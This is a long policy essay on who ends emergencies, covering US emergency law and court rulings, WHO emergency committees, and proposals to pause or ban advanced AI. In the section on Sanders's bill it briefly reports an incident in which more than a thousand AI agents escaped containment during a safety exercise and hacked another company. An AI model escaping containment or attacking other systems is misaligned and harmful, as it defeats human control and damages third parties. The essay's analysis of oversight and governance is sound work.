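A modern national emergency resembles both *Ludecke* and *Chastleton*. Under the National Emergencies Act, it starts with a declaration and ends with a proclamation, a joint resolution or a missed renewal, which makes it look like a legal status. But IEEPA also requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. This is a factual condition, as in *Chastleton*, although it concerns foreign affairs, which made the Court cautious in *Ludecke*. Unlike in *Chastleton*, a court that found the threat had passed would usually be enforcing a statutory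 limit rather than a constitutional right, because Congress could authorise most sanctions on foreign governments without any emergency.

### A "political question"

Opponents of the border wall, including environmental groups and border landowners, asked a federal court in Washington to rule that there was no emergency. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), the judge called this "a quintessential political question", one that the constitution leaves to the elected branches, and dismissed the claims under the National Emergencies Act. The judge noted that no court had ever reviewed the merits of a declaration under the Act.

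The judge gave three reasons. The declaration concerned national security and foreign policy, which courts rarely review. Congress had provided no standard for deciding whether a situation was serious enough to be an emergency. And any standard the court invented would require it to make policy choices on immigration and drugs. The plaintiffs argued that courts routinely interpret vague words in statutes, but the judge distinguished "emergency" from a word such as "genocide", which has a clear legal definition.

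The lack of a standard is the most serious of these problems, though Congress caused it by deleting the definition. Glass thinks the courts should interpret "national emergency" like any other statutory term, and points out that the Supreme Court has dismissed only three cases as political questions since the 1930s. In *Chadha*, the Court said judges could not avoid a dispute over the three branches' powers merely because it had political implications.

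### The tariff ruling

The Supreme Court had a chance to consider whether an emergency existed in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over "large and persistent" trade deficits. He used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 per cent on most imports from Canada and Mexico, 10 per cent on most from China, and at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point.

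IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that this did not include a power to impose tariffs. Tariffs are taxes, and the constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits. One trade law, for example, caps tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days. No earlier president had claimed a tariff power under IEEPA in the half-century since Congress passed it.

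Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices added that Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of such economic and political importance, even in an emergency statute. Roberts noted that the government considered emergency declarations unreviewable, which would leave a veto-proof majority in Congress as the only restraint, and he quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But the Court did not decide whether courts could review a declaration or whether the trade deficits were an emergency, and Roberts disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs".

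According to Chachko, the customs agency estimated that the ruling would require it to refund about $166 billion. Trump issued an order ending the tariffs on the day of the ruling, but on 24 March he renewed the emergency over trade deficits.

Two weeks after that renewal, Colombia's Constitutional Court annulled the emergency that Petro had used to raise taxes, because chronic budget problems were not sudden events. Trump's trade emergency might have failed a similar test. The law required an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the trade deficits as persistent in the order itself. A judge could have considered this without any secret intelligence. The government could have answered that the damage had accumulated until it became extraordinary, since Trump also blamed the deficits in the order for hollowing out American manufacturing. The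 American court did not have to decide between these views because it ruled only on the word "regulate".

### Other rulings on emergency powers

Chachko sees the tariff ruling as part of a wider shift by courts from reading emergency statutes generously to examining their wording closely. None of the rulings in the table found that there was no emergency.

| Dispute | Ruling on the emergency | Ruling on the power |
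|---|---|---|
| Border wall, district court in Washington, 2020 | Refused to decide, as a political question | Dismissed the claims under the National Emergencies Act |
| Border wall, federal appeals court in California, 2020 | None | A defence spending law did not let the president redirect the money |
| Bans on TikTok and WeChat, ordered in 2020 | None | IEEPA exempts "informational materials", which covered the platforms |
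| Pandemic ban on evictions, Supreme Court, 2021 | None | The public health statute did not authorise it |
| Vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, Supreme Court, 2022 | None | The workplace safety statute did not authorise it |
| Cancellation of student debt, Supreme Court, 2023 | None | The statute on student loans in emergencies did not authorise it |
| National Guard in Illinois, Supreme Court | None | Provisionally, no statutory authority for the deployment |
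| Tariffs, Supreme Court, 2026 | None | IEEPA does not authorise tariffs |

LampLighter (2026), in *Court*, a post on the news site Drudge Retort, reported another ruling on the National Guard in October 2026. A federal appeals court held by two votes to one that Trump lacked authority to send California's Guard to Los Angeles during protests in 2025. A Trump appointee cast the deciding vote. Farber (2026), in *The National Security Scam*, writes that courts are starting to doubt the administration's claims of emergency.

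Chachko attributes part of the change to who is suing. Foreigners under sanctions often have few rights in American courts, while TikTok and American importers can pay for good lawyers and rely on the full range of constitutional arguments. Judges may also suspect that presidents are using emergencies as a pretext.

That suspicion can affect a ruling without appearing in it. The Supreme Court at first left the ban on evictions in place, but struck it down when the case returned in 2021. By then, Congress had not renewed the ban and Covid-19 seemed less dangerous. Glass reports that some scholars think the pandemic cases were really about whether an emergency still existed. If so, the justices made the same kind of judgement as Holmes in *Chastleton*, but without taking evidence or explaining how they had reached it.

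*Ludecke* still matters because the government has used the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Within weeks, the Supreme Court required the government to give them notice and a chance to be heard before removal. When Chachko wrote, the Court had not yet decided whether a wartime statute could apply to a criminal gang.

### Making emergencies expire without a vote

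Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Congress and the courts must both act to restrain the president. The most important proposal for Congress is to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress approves it. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a 2019 Senate bill, would have given Congress thirty days to do so. Glass lists it with the Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2023 among bills with bipartisan support. None of these bills had passed both houses by early 2025.

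Under the proposal's thirty-day limit, the border emergency would have needed approval from Congress by mid-March 2019, when both houses had just voted to end it. It would probably have lapsed then, 22 months before Biden ended it. The president would have needed a majority in each house to continue it, whereas under present law he needs just over a third of one house to sustain a veto.

Automatic expiry has several weaknesses:

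- **Too many votes.** With 54 emergencies in force, Congress might renew them all in one bill without examining any. France's Parliament extended its emergency six times and never shortened an extension that the government requested.
- **Deadlock.** An emergency could lapse because Congress was too divided to vote, even though the danger continued. If the emergency supported sanctions, the government might lose its power to keep foreign assets frozen.
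- **New declarations.** A president could let an emergency lapse and declare it again the next day, unless the law forbade this.
- **Loyal majorities.** A president whose party controls both houses might get approval for a weak claim. Ackerman's rising majorities would make this harder each time, but would make deadlock more likely.

Congress could reduce the first two problems by exempting sanctions under IEEPA. That would remove most of the votes, but a blanket exemption would also have covered the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs. It might be better to put long-running sanctions in ordinary statutes. Congress has had more than 46 years to decide what to do about Iranian government property, so that policy does not need to depend on an emergency.

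A president who wanted to keep his powers could veto the reform, and Congress would again need two-thirds of each house to override him. Vermeule's objection to Ackerman, that politicians who exploit emergencies will not vote to restrain themselves, applies here too. A bill that took effect only after the next presidential election might attract more support, because neither party would know which party's president it would restrain. Chachko doubts that Congress will act while it is so polarised.

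### Letting courts review the facts

Glass wants courts to decide whether a national emergency exists, at least when the political parties disagree about whether there is one. He calls such cases "partisan emergencies" and gives the border wall as an example. Courts could do this without a new statute, though Congress could make it easier by defining "national emergency". Colombia shows that a court can apply a fairly simple test of whether an event was real, sudden and beyond what ordinary powers could handle.

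Critics can raise the same doubts about judicial competence that arose in Britain and Strasbourg. If judges defer too heavily, their rulings may also make weak claims look lawful, as Sheeran warned. More is at stake than in a dispute over one power. Sanctions can continue if a court decides that IEEPA does not allow tariffs under the same emergency, but a ruling that there is no emergency would end every power that depends on the declaration at once, and a mistake could do serious harm. Judges could limit the harm by delaying the effect of their ruling, but that would leave unjustified powers in force for longer.

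American courts are also slow and cannot start a case themselves. The tariff ruling came more than a year after Trump's first tariff orders, even though the Court had to decide only what a statute meant. In the border wall case, the judge held that two of the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown the necessary injury. An emergency that harms nobody in a way the courts recognise could continue without review.

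Chachko proposes a narrower rule for courts, "authority-matching". When a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, a court would ask whether a more specific law normally governs the subject. If one does, the court would presume the emergency statute does not override it. A president who wanted tariffs would have to use the trade laws, with their caps, investigations and time limits. She prefers this to Roberts's demand for clear authorisation because almost any response to a real emergency is important, and Congress, unable to foresee every danger, writes emergency statutes in vague terms.

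Authority-matching suits judges because they compare statutes and leave others to assess threats. It would prevent some of the worst uses of emergency powers. But it would not help someone who argues that the emergency ended years ago, if the statute clearly grants the power being used, such as freezing foreign property. That person would need a court willing to do what Holmes did in 1924 and send the case to a trial judge to find out whether the conditions behind the law still existed.

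## The World Health Organization: an expert committee and the end of a health emergency

In May 2023 a committee of scientists advised the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, that the COVID-19 emergency should end. The agency's head ended it the next day. None of the courts and committees in the earlier cases had found that a validly declared emergency had since passed. The scientists met every few months to consider whether this one had, and they could use counts of deaths and hospital patients to decide. They also had an easier task than the judges, because no government lost any legal power when this emergency ended.

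### How the Regulations divide the work

The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, bind 197 countries. They allow WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Gavi's *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* explains that this is not the same as a pandemic. HIV/AIDS spread around the world but was never declared such an emergency, and several declared emergencies were not pandemics.

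An Emergency Committee advises the Director-General on whether an event is an emergency, whether the emergency has ended and what WHO should recommend. He chooses its members from expert panels, mainly a roster to which each state can name one person. They must have relevant expertise and come from different regions, and at least one should be nominated by an affected state. He also convenes the meetings, sets the agenda and supplies the information. The members elect their own chair but give their views only when the Director-General asks. An affected state can propose ending the emergency and argue its case before the committee.

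The Director-General makes the final decision. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has held the post since 2017, told a press conference that the committee's members do not formally vote, because a vote would amount to a decision and their role is to advise (transcript in WHO, 2022). One argument for this arrangement is that a declaration can damage a country's trade and tourism, and the Director-General, unlike the committee, is elected by WHO's member states and answers to them. But he also chooses the experts who review the emergency he declared, and he may reject their advice.

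### The three-month limit

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues "temporary recommendations" on matters such as quarantine, vaccination and the screening of travellers. States may ignore them. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General consults the committee and then extends them, for up to three months at a time.

The emergency itself has no expiry date, so the default rule applies only to the recommendations, but the need to renew them has led to regular reviews of whether the emergency continues. In the current Ebola emergency, Tedros issued the first set on 22 May 2026, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met again on 18 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, and on 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).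 Both times it advised that the emergency continued, and new recommendations followed about a week later. This was not a difficult judgement, given that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

The Regulations also bar temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, after an emergency is declared. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, which put the limit in 2021, but WHO was still issuing recommendations in 2023. The polio emergency, declared in 2014, was also still in force in 2023. There is no obvious basis for this in the Regulations, unless each finding that an emergency continues counts as a new declaration.

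### Ending the COVID-19 emergency

The committee on COVID-19 met fifteen times. At its fourteenth meeting, in January 2023, it thought the pandemic might be approaching an "inflexion point" but advised keeping the emergency in place. At its fifteenth, in May, it advised ending the emergency. Readers can compare the evidence from the two meetings in WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) and its report on the fifteenth.

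| | 27 January 2023 | 4 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's rating of the global risk | High | High |
| Deaths | More than 170,000 reported in eight weeks | Weekly deaths falling |
| Over-60s with a full first course of vaccine | 81% | 82% |
| Variants | Less often severe, but future ones unpredictable | No sign of greater severity, but still evolving |
| Data from member states | Substantially reduced | Significantly reduced |
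| Committee's advice | Keep the emergency | End it |

The fall in deaths was the main improvement. Vaccination had barely changed, and the data had not recovered. As countries lost interest in the disease, they counted fewer cases and sequenced fewer samples, so the committee had less and less evidence for judging whether the danger was over.

In January, committee members had also discussed whether the world would stop paying attention to COVID-19 if the emergency ended, and what harm ending it might do. They asked WHO's staff to propose other ways of keeping governments' attention and to find out how an end would affect the authorisation of vaccines, tests and drugs. By May, the staff reported that products with WHO's emergency authorisation would remain available. The emergency seems to have lasted through the spring partly because WHO was not ready to end it. Readiness is a sensible concern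 for a health agency, but it has little to do with whether the event was still extraordinary. The French judge who refused to end the state of emergency in 2016 had similarly counted the usefulness of the powers in favour of keeping them.

In May the committee went through the three parts of the definition. It accepted that the virus would go on circulating and evolving, but concluded that it was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". Tedros agreed and called COVID-19 "an established and ongoing health issue".

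On this reasoning, an emergency can end while the danger remains, because the danger has become ordinary. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned in nearly the opposite way in *Marshall*, treating the emergency as lasting until normality returned. WHO's approach is closer to that of Colombia's Constitutional Court, which does not accept a chronic problem as grounds for an emergency. WHO's approach suits dangers that have no clear end, since ordinary health programmes can take over. Its drawback is that a disease may lose emergency status while still killing many people.

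The committee could perhaps have acted sooner. Tedros said on 5 May that the pandemic had been on a downward trend for more than a year and that most countries had already gone back to normal life (Gumbrecht, Howard and McPhillips, *WHO says Covid-19 is no longer a global health emergency*). But ending the emergency in the autumn of 2022 would have come shortly before a winter in which 170,000 people died in eight weeks.

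Along with the decision, Tedros issued another set of temporary recommendations, which the Regulations allow him to do even after an emergency has ended. He also planned to convene a separate Review Committee to advise on long-term "standing" recommendations. Unlike in France and Turkey, only advice remained in effect after the emergency.

### Governments kept their own dates

Governments took their powers to close schools and confine people to their homes from national law, not from WHO's declaration, and gave them up on their own timetables. South Africa ended its state of disaster in April 2022, thirteen months before WHO announced the end of the global emergency. The United States ended its national emergency in April 2023, but a separate public health emergency was due to run until 11 May, six days after WHO's announcement, according to AABB's *WHO Ends COVID-19 Public Health Emergency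 Designation* (2023). Ireland's health minister called the announcement "a symbolic end to the pandemic" in the Department of Health's *Minister for Health and Chief Medical Officer welcome World Health Organization's lifting*.

A government may go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would work as well. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than a day, it must generally inform WHO within 48 hours and explain why. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it. The government that imposed the measure must also review it within three months.

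WHO's recommendations were sometimes less restrictive than the measures governments had in place. In January 2023, while the emergency was still in force, WHO advised countries not to require proof of vaccination from international travellers. A government that cited the emergency to justify this requirement was therefore acting against WHO's advice for that emergency.

### Mpox: nine against, six in favour

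In 2022 mpox, then called monkeypox, a viral disease related to smallpox, spread to dozens of countries that had never reported it. The committee first met on 23 June. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* records that eleven members thought the outbreak was not an emergency, three thought it was, and Tedros followed the majority. A month later the number of reported cases had risen from 3,040 to more than 16,000. The committee met again on 21 July and could not reach a consensus, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour. Two days later Tedros declared one, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's recommendation.

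Tedros said he had acted as a "tie-breaker". Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, denied that Tedros had gone against the committee, since it had not reached a consensus. That description was generous, because the members had split nine to six. But Tedros was free to go against the committee, because its advice is only one of five things the Director-General must consider. The others include information from the affected states, the scientific evidence and the risk of international spread.

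WHO published the members' arguments in its report on the July meeting. Supporters of a declaration thought the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. Nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading, and immunity to this family of viruses had declined since the eradication of smallpox. Opponents replied that WHO's own assessment of the risk had not changed since June. The disease was usually mild, most cases were in twelve countries, and the great majority were among men who have sex with men, so targeted measures might stop it. In June the committee had drawn up nine considerations for reassessing the outbreak, and only two had changed significantly.

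Members also disagreed about what a declaration would do. Supporters expected it to bring money, political commitment and fairer access to vaccines. Opponents feared that it would increase stigma, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and create public demand for vaccines that doctors needed to use sparingly. Members could accept all the same figures and still disagree about these effects, which is a reason to leave the decision to an official rather than to scientists. But the disagreement also lets the official choose whichever expert opinion suits him.

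Tedros and the committee have agreed about ending emergencies. In the autumn of 2022 the committee advised keeping the mpox emergency in place, and he did so (WHO 2022). He ended it on 11 May 2023 (WHO, *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*). A second mpox emergency, over a new upsurge in Africa, lasted from August 2024 to September 2025. He has overridden a majority of the committee to start an emergency but not to prolong one. Under the Regulations, he could keep an emergency in place even if the committee considered it over.

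On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared the Ebola emergency before the committee had met, the first Director-General to do so, according to his remarks published by WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he relied on a paragraph of the Regulations that applies when the affected states accept that there is an emergency, and that requires him to ask the committee only about recommendations. This saved time in a fast-moving epidemic, but experts are less likely to object to an emergency that WHO has already announced.

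### Criticism and the amended Regulations

Critics have complained that there is no level between a full emergency and none. Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist, said in Devex's *What is a public health emergency* that the mpox committee would clearly have chosen an intermediate alert in June 2022 if one had existed. Tedros also said that the Regulations needed to be "sharpened".

The definition has no numerical threshold. This makes decisions hard to predict, but a fixed number would work badly across different diseases. WHO declared the mpox emergency after five reported deaths, and it was preparing to end the COVID-19 emergency when that disease was killing about 3,000 people a day.

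Complaints about secrecy and conflicts of interest go back to the influenza pandemic of 2009, when WHO withheld the names of every committee member except the chair until the emergency was over. Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. In 2011 a panel of outside experts chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. WHO now names the members. At each meeting an ethics officer reminds them to disclose any financial, professional or intellectual interest, and WHO reported no conflicts at the mpox meeting of July 2022 or at the last two on COVID-19. WHO relies on members' own disclosures, and the meeting reports do not describe what members declared.

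The discussions remain confidential. This can protect members from pressure by their own governments, but it also makes it hard to tell how divided they were. The public learned of the nine-to-six split only because a journalist asked. By contrast, members of the Review Committee have an express right to attach a dissent to its report.

Amendments that member states adopted in 2024 came into force on 19 September 2025. The amended articles appear in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). Four of the changes affect how an emergency begins, ends or comes under review:

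- **The test for ending.** The Director-General ends an emergency because it "no longer meets the relevant definition". This should make it harder to keep one going just to hold governments' attention, although he may still consider "other relevant information".
- **Publication.** He must send states the evidence behind his recommendations and the names of the committee's members, as well as its views, and then make this information public.
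- **Rules for members.** WHO's general regulations for expert committees now expressly apply to the Emergency Committee.
- **A higher level of alert.** He can declare a "pandemic emergency" if a disease is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, and requires a stronger international response.

Gostin had wanted a level below the existing emergency level. States rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" and instead added a level above the existing one. The Director-General still chooses the committee's members and makes the final decision. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the amendments, seven of them because they needed parliamentary approval first.

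## What AI proposals say about who lifts the restrictions

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the United States Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) pointed out that only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, and that no vote followed the speech. Sanders asked Congress to pass a bill banning superintelligence (usually defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) and pausing the development of other advanced AI. Scientists, campaigners and AI companies have also proposed stopping or slowing AI development until it is safer. Most of these proposals describe what has to change before the restrictions end, but few name anyone to decide whether it has changed.

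### Whether AI is an emergency

Sanders pointed to recent failures in banking, air travel and email, which had raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. President Trump said he was not worried about them. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is a reasonable argument for precautions, but it gives little guidance on when to end them, because some doubt about advanced AI will always remain.

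The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns of the opposite danger in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes that concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He does not seem to reject such powers altogether. His *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) considered how state governments could continue after an AI emergency, and raised the question of which powers state legislatures might need and for how long.

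A reviewer would find it hard to say when a preventive emergency had ended. When Sanders announced his bill in September, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. A court could investigate that incident, but Sanders mainly fears what a future system might do, and studying a past attack would not show whether that danger had passed. The danger also would not decline on its own, as an epidemic can. A model that can break into computer networks keeps that ability, so the danger falls only if people get better at controlling such models or defending against them. Most of the proposals therefore make lifting the restrictions depend on progress in safety.

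Sanders's bill would not need an emergency declaration. Its restrictions would be ordinary law, so the National Emergencies Act's yearly renewal requirement would not apply, and the bill's wording would determine when the restrictions end.

China is preparing for AI emergencies through its general disaster system, whose four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes a way to carry out the first two. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them and plan safety measures for each level of risk. These tests could help the authorities recognise the start of an emergency, but deciding when one is over belongs to the later phases.

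### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon.

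The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. To establish a scientific consensus, somebody would have to choose the scientists, decide whether those who work for AI companies count, and set how many dissenters would rule out a consensus. WHO's mpox committee split nine to six over a disease that was already spreading, and these scientists might find it harder to agree because they would have to predict the behaviour of systems that nobody had built. A few sceptics could keep the prohibition in force if the consensus had to be nearly unanimous, but with a lower threshold, a government could announce a consensus after consulting experts it had picked.

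Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends on who interprets the figures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the institute, reported a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95 per cent would include anyone with no opinion, and people who want regulation do not necessarily oppose the race. The statement also does not specify which country's public must agree.

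Specifying who would judge would probably have made it harder to get both Rice and Bannon to sign the statement. There is also a principled reason to make the decision partly political. Bengio argued that the public should have a much stronger say in decisions that will shape everyone's future, and a panel of scientists could not give the public that say.

Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban or "even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, developers must prove that their systems are safe, much as drug companies must for a new medicine, and no government has to keep justifying the prohibition. This fairly answers the charge that the prohibition would be a permanent emergency, but drug companies submit their evidence to a regulator, and the statement does not provide one.

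### Sanders's two bills

A draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), dated 24 March, quotes the Statement on Superintelligence and an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". That wording set a minimum length for the pause but no end date.

The next day Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new AI data centres. Under the ending clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", and only a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium" could lift it.

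Any American statute without an end date lasts until Congress repeals it, so the clause mainly adds certainty. Nobody could argue that a weaker AI law had ended the moratorium by implication, and a court could settle a dispute by reading the new law, without assessing how dangerous AI was. The drawback is that ending the moratorium would require a bill to win a majority in both houses and the president's signature. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, so a minority could keep the restrictions in force, whereas Ackerman's escalator lets a minority end emergency powers.

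The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders promoted in December, would end its restrictions differently. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and the pause on other advanced AI temporary, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until a new federal regulator was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A board of AI experts would give the regulator independent advice.

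This makes the end of the pause depend on the regulator's readiness, which is easier to verify than the safety of AI. It also gives the pause the clear purpose of allowing time to write the rules. But the summary does not name anyone to certify that the rules are adequate. The obvious candidate is the regulator, which would also enforce the restrictions. It would be a cabinet-level agency, whose head the president can normally choose and dismiss. A president could therefore end the pause quickly by having the agency issue weak rules, or prolong it by letting the drafting continue for years.

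The agency's power to classify models could matter even more. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is much broader than the usual one, and some models already on the market arguably meet it. If the agency classified a model as superintelligence, the permanent ban would apply even after the pause ended, and the agency would supervise the model's destruction.

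The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Gioino reports that Sanders plans to bring it back in January. Trump could still veto it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it under present conditions. Its draft treaty to prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, run by a director-general and overseen by an executive council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats but no veto, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten.

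The treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a level leading models passed years ago, and bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the agency can refuse them.

Different parts of these restrictions end in different ways.

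| Decision | Who decides | Vote needed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Executive council | Majority | The change lapses |
| Raise a training limit | Executive council, on the agency's proposal | Majority | The limit stays |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical technology | Executive council, if the director-general considers it safe | Two-thirds | The ban applies |
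| Resume a training run that the agency has paused | The agency | None specified | The pause continues |
| Amend the treaty | All member states | No votes against | The treaty continues |

The treaty has unlimited duration. Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but no article specifies which conditions would have to change. A third of the member states must support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and a single vote against then defeats it. If the executive council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a state objects within ninety days. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI cites as a precedent, has 191 parties. In a treaty of that size, one government that benefited from holding its rivals back could keep the ban in force for everyone.

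A government that thought the danger had passed could not easily leave the agreement. It could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But during those months it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still use force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

A simple majority of the council can raise the limits on training, which makes them much easier to relax than the treaty is to amend. In principle, a majority could raise them so far that little of the ban on large training runs remained. The treaty requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose, but it does not assign anyone to decide when a higher limit amounts to one. The voting rules are also inconsistent, because the council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt a single activity but only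 a simple majority to raise the limit for everybody.

Emergency changes come under closer review. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster the agency monitors, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Council members first seek consensus and vote if they have not reached it within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough.

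This default rule requires the official who takes an emergency power to persuade others to continue it, as Ackerman recommends for governments. But the council reviews the change only once. Once approved, the change has no expiry date, so anyone who later doubted it would have to make a new proposal. The article also does not stop the director-general from reissuing a rejected change the next day.

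The agency would have more freedom when pausing a particular training run. If its monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could stop the run until it considered continuing safe. A state that disagreed could use the treaty's dispute procedure, which leads to the executive council. The agency would also produce much of the evidence for decisions about the limits by testing existing models, and governments might receive only a summary of the results. A conference of all the member states would review how the treaty was working every three years, but it could not end the ban without an amendment.

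MIRI presents the text as an illustration. Its drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They also doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. If they are right, an automatic end date would be dangerous, because the ban might lapse when nobody could tell whether lifting it was safe. The drafters note that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end anyway. The United States left a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, even though the missiles had not become any less dangerous.

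A later MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists possible conditions for lifting the halt. The council it proposes would begin with the United States and China rather than fifteen states. A reviewer could check whether written conditions had been met, but the first governments to apply them would be rivals with large AI industries of their own.

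### Ending the use of force

The draft treaty's most extreme power is the "protective action". If there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence, a member state may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

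A protective action must end as soon as any one of three things happens:

1. The agency certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased.
2. The target surrenders or destroys its chips or other relevant assets, and somebody verifies this.
3. The acting state tells the agency that, in its own judgement, the threat has abated.

Under the third rule, the acting state's judgement of its own emergency can only end the action early, because any one of the three rules is enough to end it. If a member state bombs a secret data centre and the agency then certifies that the training there has stopped, the bombing must end, even if the acting state believes the danger remains.

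The acting state would still have much of the control. The agency might be unable to send inspectors to a site under attack, or the target might refuse to admit them. Without a certificate or a verified surrender, the action would continue until the acting state decided to stop. The executive council must review every protective action and can call for sanctions if it finds one unnecessary or disproportionate. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto that finding, but a nuclear power could ignore it.

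### Limits that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies had promised to stop under certain conditions long before Sanders's speech. His office quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its technology outgrew the company's ability to operate it safely, and similar promises from Meta and Anthropic. Under such promises, each company decides when it must stop and when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

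On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that all the leading companies would share. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards before each increase in capability. The restrictions would therefore ease in stages, and somebody would have to judge the safeguards at every stage.

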